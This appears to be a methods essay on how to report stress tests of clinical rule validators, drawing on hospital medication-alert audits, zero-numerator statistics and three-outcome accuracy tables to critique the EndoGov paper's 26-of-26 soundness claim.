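A validator that passes in the developer's laboratory may behave differently once a hospital has installed and adjusted it. Hospitals have used Leapfrog's test to check their installed systems since 2009. Each hospital enters 9 to 13 invented patients into its live ordering system or an exact copy, and a clinician who regularly prescribes there enters the orders. According to Classen and colleagues, almost all the dangerous orders in the test come from real incidents in which patients were injured or died.

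In a study of 2,314 hospitals, the average share of dangerous orders that prompted a correct warning rose from 53.9% in 2009 to 65.6% in 2018. The systems did much better on basic checks, such as allergies and single doses (85.6% in 2018), than on checks that mostly need more facts about the patient, such as laboratory results, age or diagnosis (46.1%). For drugs that were unsafe because of a diagnosis, the figure was 33.2%.

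Configuration accounts for much of the shortfall. Co, Strasberg and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed*, tested Medi-Span, a commercial set of drug rules, with every alert switched on. It scored 94%, while the 358 hospitals that used it between 2017 and 2019 averaged between 61% and 69% each year. Hospitals can switch off types of alert or raise the severity at which they appear, often because doctors start to ignore warnings when there are too many. The comparison did not count needless alerts, so the 94% does not mean that hospitals should switch everything on. But the variation between hospitals is hard to defend. In 2024, 16 hospitals in one health system, all with the same record software and drug rules, scored from 26% to 89%.

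Recent scores average about 75%, and nearly 3,000 hospitals took the test in 2024. Leapfrog Group's *New Leapfrog Hospital Safety Grades Show Significant Improvement in Patient Safety Nationwide* (2026) reports that 90% of hospitals met its standard for ordering systems in 2025, up from 66% in 2018. According to Leapfrog Group's *Factsheet* (2026), the standard requires hospitals to enter at least 85% of medication orders by computer and their systems to warn of at least 60% of common serious prescribing errors. A hospital can therefore meet the standard while its software misses 40% of the dangerous test orders.

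Some evidence links higher scores to less harm to patients. Classen and colleagues cite earlier research in which hospitals had four fewer preventable drug injuries per 100 admissions for every 5% increase in the score. This is a correlation, and hospitals that configure their alerts well may be safer for other reasons too.

Leapfrog gives each hospital a slightly different, randomly generated test of equal difficulty, so nobody can prepare for specific orders. Gárate and colleagues prefer a fixed set with a version number, which makes any change in behaviour easy to trace to a change in the rules. A developer can get both advantages by using a fixed set during development and keeping another set hidden until release.

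Even a test on the live system can make it look better than it is, because the invented patients have complete records. Co and colleagues report that most hospitals struggle to keep pregnancy status accurate in their records. A warning about a drug that harms the fetus may appear for a test patient whose record lists her as pregnant, but not for a real patient whose pregnancy nobody has entered.

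## What a perfect stress-test score shows and how to report it

EndoGov's validator intercepted all 26 constructed cases, which Dai and colleagues report as a rate of 100%. A perfect score can support a forecast of how the validator will do on other cases if the testers drew the test cases at random, but even then 26 successes would prove fairly little. Readers may still take the percentage as such a forecast.

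### If the cases were a random sample

Suppose the 26 cases were violations drawn at random from all those the validator will ever be run on. Let p be its catch rate, the share of those violations that it flags. The chance that it flags every case in a sample of n is pⁿ. A validator with a catch rate of 80% would get a perfect score on 26 cases only 0.3% of the time, so a perfect score is good evidence against a rate that low. A validator with a catch rate of 95% would get a perfect score 26% of the time.

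Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%. Setting pⁿ = 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 0.05^(1/n)

which is the one-sided 95% lower bound on the catch rate. For 26 cases it is 89.1%. If the true rate were any lower, a perfect score would have had less than a 5% chance. Solving for n instead gives the number of cases a tester needs to support a given rate, n = ln 0.05 / ln p, rounded up.

| Cases, all caught | Lower bound on the catch rate |
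|---|---|
| 5 (EndoGov's null cases) | 54.9% |
| 13 (its contradictory decisions and boundary stages) | 79.4% |
| 26 (all its cases) | 89.1% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |
| 2,995 | 99.9% |

These numbers apply only if the validator misses no cases. If it missed one, the tester would need 473 cases instead of 299 to support a rate of 99%.

Doctors use the same calculation for complications that nobody has seen yet. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a shortcut from a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* If none of n patients has had a complication, we can be 95% confident that its rate is at most about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. For 26 cases, the shortcut gives a miss rate of up to 11.5%, close to the exact 10.9%. Eypasch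 and colleagues applied it to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder, none of which reported a major vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. Depending on the series, the data were compatible with a rate as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100.

In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) discuss another of Hanley and Lippman-Hand's examples. None of 167 patients had a serious reaction to a new contrast agent, a substance that makes tissues show up on a scan. The old agent caused serious reactions in 15 of every 10,000 patients. The upper limit on the new agent's risk is 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's risk. If the two agents were equally risky, a group of 167 patients would have no serious reactions 78% of the time, so the perfect record hardly distinguishes between them.

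A report also needs to name the method used to calculate its interval, since the methods differ most when samples are small. The University of York's *single event*, a note on samples in which no event occurs, uses a two-sided interval with 2.5% on each side. For 26 out of 26, this gives a lower bound of 86.8%, compared with 89.1% for the one-sided method. Wu and colleagues use the Wilson interval for their checker of language-model answers. When no violations got through in 200 scenarios, the upper bound on the violation rate was 1.9%, whereas the one-sided bound would be 1.5%.

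### Why a cautious limit can be a bad estimate

Winkler and colleagues warn against treating a cautious limit as the most likely value. Their example is one author's newborn daughter, the first baby to test positive in a screening programme after about 13,000 correct negative results. The disorder affects about one baby in 250,000. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.023% for the test's false-positive rate, and at that rate the baby had a 1.8% chance of having the disorder. Their own estimate of the rate, which also drew on expert knowledge of the test, was lower and gave a 5.3% chance, so using the cautious limit made the disorder look less likely.

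A hospital could make this mistake with a validator's false alarms. Suppose a validator raises no false alarms on 100 compliant decisions drawn at random from practice. Suppose also that 1% of all decisions break a rule and the validator flags every one of them. If the hospital assumes that the false-alarm rate is at its limit of 3%, it will expect only about 25% of flags to be right, and its clinicians may start to ignore them. If all false-alarm rates seemed equally plausible before the test, the best estimate after it is about 1%, which would make about half of the flags right.

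Winkler and colleagues recommend combining the count with what people already knew, but the result depends heavily on that starting assumption. After 20 trials without an event, the 95% limit ranges from almost zero to 13.3% under assumptions that statisticians commonly treat as neutral. For EndoGov, we already know that two patients wrongly got the stage IA exception, so the miss rate is probably above zero whatever the score on the 26 cases.

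### Why the bound does not apply to constructed cases

The formula pⁿ describes a process that involves chance. A deterministic program involves none, so the chance has to come from how testers sample the cases. Dai and colleagues wrote their cases rather than sampling them, so the bound of 89.1% doesn't refer to any population of patients or forms. A tester could run one case 299 times, get 299 correct verdicts and calculate a catch rate of at least 99%, but the runs after the first would add no information.

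A success establishes how the validator handles a single input. If the validator flags "low risk" for a particular p53abn tumour at stage II, the same version will flag it every time. That is more certain than any percentage, but very narrow. The coding of EndoGov's form used earlier to count test cases allows 7,956 violations on complete, consistent forms. Even if all 26 cases were among them, they would cover only 0.3%.

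For a small form, a developer can reach a conclusion about all inputs without statistics, either by running every input or by proving the property. Inputs such as free text require a sampling plan. The tester defines the population, such as everyone a hospital treated last year, draws cases from it at random, and sets the number of cases and their expected answers before the test.

A model's own violations may be too rare to collect easily. If it breaks a rule in 2% of patients, a tester would have to examine about 15,000 patients to find 299 violations. It takes less work to draw 299 patients and give each one a wrong label chosen at random. The resulting bound would apply to random wrong labels, and the validator might do worse on the mistakes the model tends to make.

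Drawing many records doesn't help much if they share the same few faults. Das and colleagues found that two fields of their system agreed in 99.29% of about 1.7 million rows. A standard 95% interval would run from 99.28% to 99.31%, but they don't give one because the rows are nested within patients and datasets and so are not independent. The 12,117 disagreements came from only five patterns, each repeated for nearly every patient in one dataset, and the influenza dataset accounted for three-quarters of the disagreements. One more dataset could easily move the rate far outside the interval. Instead of an interval, Das and colleagues report the exact number of records that passed each check.

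The 450 faults that Das and colleagues seeded raise the same problem. Detecting all 450 would give a lower bound of 99.3% on the detection rate if the faults were treated as independent, but 54.9% if they were counted as five kinds of error. Neither figure is right, since Das and colleagues chose the five kinds themselves.

The formula suits EndoGov's audit of real patients better than its stress test. All 201 patients whose trigger reached the form got the label the rule requires, which gives an upper limit of 1.5% on the conditional violation rate. This limit applies to hospitals whose patients resemble those in the dataset. Adding back the 12 borderline patients raises it to 2.9%, assuming all their triggers reached the form.

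### What well-chosen cases can add

For some faults, 26 well-chosen cases can reveal more than thousands of random ones. Suppose one patient in 10,000 has a POLE-mutated tumour at stage IVB. A random sample of 2,995 patients would contain no such patient 74% of the time, so the validator could get a perfect score despite the missing stage limit in its POLE rule. A single constructed case would expose the fault, provided the expected answer came from the guideline.

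One constructed case can also stand for many others if the tester knows how the program works. If the code compares eGFR with 30 and does nothing else with the number, correct verdicts at 29 and 30 show that it handles every other value correctly. Those two verdicts are not enough if the code also contains a special clause for patients on dialysis. The tester's knowledge of the code justifies generalizing from the tested cases, and adding more cases between 31 and 90 would not strengthen the conclusion.

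The tester must therefore have anticipated the fault, or at least the kind of input that exposes it. The validator got a perfect score on EndoGov's 26 cases despite the fault in its stage IA exception, so either none of the cases reached the faulty code or the expected answers contained the same mistake.

Seeding faults in the rules would measure how well the cases detect them. A result such as "the 26 cases exposed 45 of 50 seeded faults" would be more informative than "26 out of 26", although it would still depend on which faults the testers thought to seed.

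A developer who repairs the program after every failure and reruns the same cases will eventually get 100%, however poor the first result was. That score shows that the repairs worked, but new cases would be a better guide to the remaining faults. Dai and colleagues do not report whether 26 out of 26 was their first result.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* (2007), a guide to collecting evidence on the harms of treatments, recommends that when a study reports no harm, readers ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long. Testing a validator thoroughly includes comparing the final label with the guideline instead of counting any flag as a success.

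### A table with three verdicts

A score such as 26 out of 26 has only two outcomes, caught and missed. A validator that can also return "cannot tell" needs a third outcome, and compliant controls need their own row. The following results are invented and cover 200 cases. "Violation" means that the label breaks a rule given the patient state.

| | Flagged | Accepted | Undetermined | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
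| Violation | 70 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
| Compliant decision | 4 | 66 | 30 | 100 |

The validator left 50 cases undetermined, and its results depend on how the developer counts them:

| Treatment of undetermined cases | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude them | 70/80 = 87.5% | 4/70 = 5.7% |
| Count them as flagged | 90/100 = 90% | 34/100 = 34% |
| Count them as accepted | 70/100 = 70% | 4/100 = 4% |
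| Count them all as errors | 70/100 = 70% | 34/100 = 34% |

The second row describes a hospital that blocks every undetermined decision, and the third row describes one that releases them all. A developer who counted undetermined violations as caught and undetermined compliant decisions as accepted could advertise a catch rate of 90% with 4% false alarms. A hospital could achieve both figures only if clinicians reviewed all 50 undetermined cases, a quarter of the total, and got every one right.

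To test soundness, the tester fills in the table again, using the facts on the form to judge which decisions are violations. A sound validator flags every case in the first row. If the validator in the invented example is sound, the 10 violations it accepted must be cases in which the form was wrong or incomplete.

Radiologists have had a similar debate about CT scans of the heart's arteries, where some vessels can't be read. A 2012 meta-analysis by Schuetz and colleagues compared ways of counting these unreadable results. According to NEJM Clinician's summary, studies commonly excluded them or counted them all as positive or all as negative, and these choices can overstate accuracy. The meta-analysis used 26 studies that reported enough detail for a three-by-two table of scan result (positive, negative or unreadable) against disease (present or absent).

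*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* recommends counting unclear results as errors, a practice known as "intention to diagnose" (the last row of the second table above). The choice of method can change the result greatly. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Coronary CT Angiography* (2025), 78 of 285 vessels were unreadable. The scans were right for 87% of vessels when the researchers excluded those 78, and for 66% when they included them.

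Counting every unreadable result as an error can also make accuracy look too low. *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects* (2014) reanalysed the same 26 studies with a statistical model that allows for missing results. Its estimates of accuracy were close to those from simply excluding the unreadable scans, while intention to diagnose gave lower ones. Excluding unreadable cases introduces little bias if they resemble the rest. In EndoGov's main dataset, however, excluding patients without direct test results would remove nearly all the NSMP patients and nobody else. If developers publish the full table, readers can apply whichever method suits their hospital.

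Wu and colleagues report two violation rates that can differ widely on the same test. The main rate covers only what the user sees, while the "strict" rate also counts every withheld answer as a violation. When the checker blocked answers without trying to repair them, Qwen 2.5 7B had a main rate of 3.0% and a strict rate of 82.0%, because the checker withheld 81% of the answers.

### What a report should state

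The table below lists what readers need to interpret a stress test and shows how much of it Dai and colleagues report.

| Item | Why it matters | In the EndoGov paper |
|---|---|---|
| Version of the rules and program | A change to either can undo a success | Guidelines and 12 rules, but no version number |
| Who wrote the expected answers, when and from what source | Answers taken from the rules repeat any mistakes in them | Not stated |
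| Every case, with its verdict and final label | Readers can look for gaps and rerun the test | Four categories with counts |
| Score on the first run, and later repairs | Repeated repairs can turn any score into 100% | Not stated |
| Policy for nulls | Flagging a gap is safer than filling it with a default | Not stated |
| Compliant controls | A validator that flags everything catches every violation | None mentioned |
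| Exclusions | The failures may be among them | 12 patients left out of the audit |
| Conditional and end-to-end violation rates, with counts | They separate faults in the rule layer from missed triggers | Both rates |
| Referral load | A system can look safe because it withholds most answers | 33.1% or 82.1% of patients, depending on the dataset and policy |

The paper's strengths are in the lower part of the table. Dai and colleagues report the denominators of their violation rates side by side and disclose that the excluded patients include both known violations. They describe the stress test itself in much less detail.

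A version number matters because guidelines change. Dai and colleagues estimate that one person needs three to five working days to update the system for a new guideline, including tests and clinical approval. A score from before the update applies only to the old rules. Some expected answers will also change, so the developer has to revise the test cases and rerun them all.

Publishing the case list does the most to make a result checkable. Das and colleagues published a file that identifies each of their 12,117 disagreements by dataset, record, disease and feature, so readers can see that there were only five patterns. They also released the code, the rules and the faulty records they had constructed. In their test of 30 patients, they decided to count any case that crashed the program. Dropping crashes from a stress test may remove the most serious failures, because a decision can go through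 unchecked when a validator stops working.

Dai and colleagues state that their reproducibility package contains the rules and the validator's logic, so other researchers could add the missing controls and write expected answers from the guideline. They could then run the validator on all 53,760 combinations of form and label and list every disagreement with the expected answers, so they would no longer need to ask what 26 cases represent.

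### EndoGov's claim, rewritten

Dai and colleagues write that intercepting all 26 cases confirms soundness. Elsewhere in the paper they say that the validator "is not a proof system", which is closer to what the test supports. A more exact version of the claim has to keep the word "intercepted", which they do not define. Using only their published results, it could read:

> The validator intercepted all 26 test cases we constructed: 8 decisions that contradicted a rule, 5 forms with missing or null fields, 8 abnormal combinations of inputs and 5 stages at a boundary. We report no compliant controls, so the test does not measure false alarms. The result is consistent with soundness but does not establish it for other inputs. In our main dataset, the system wrongly applied an exception to the p53 rule in two patients. The validator cannot detect a violation hidden by missing or incorrect upstream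 evidence.
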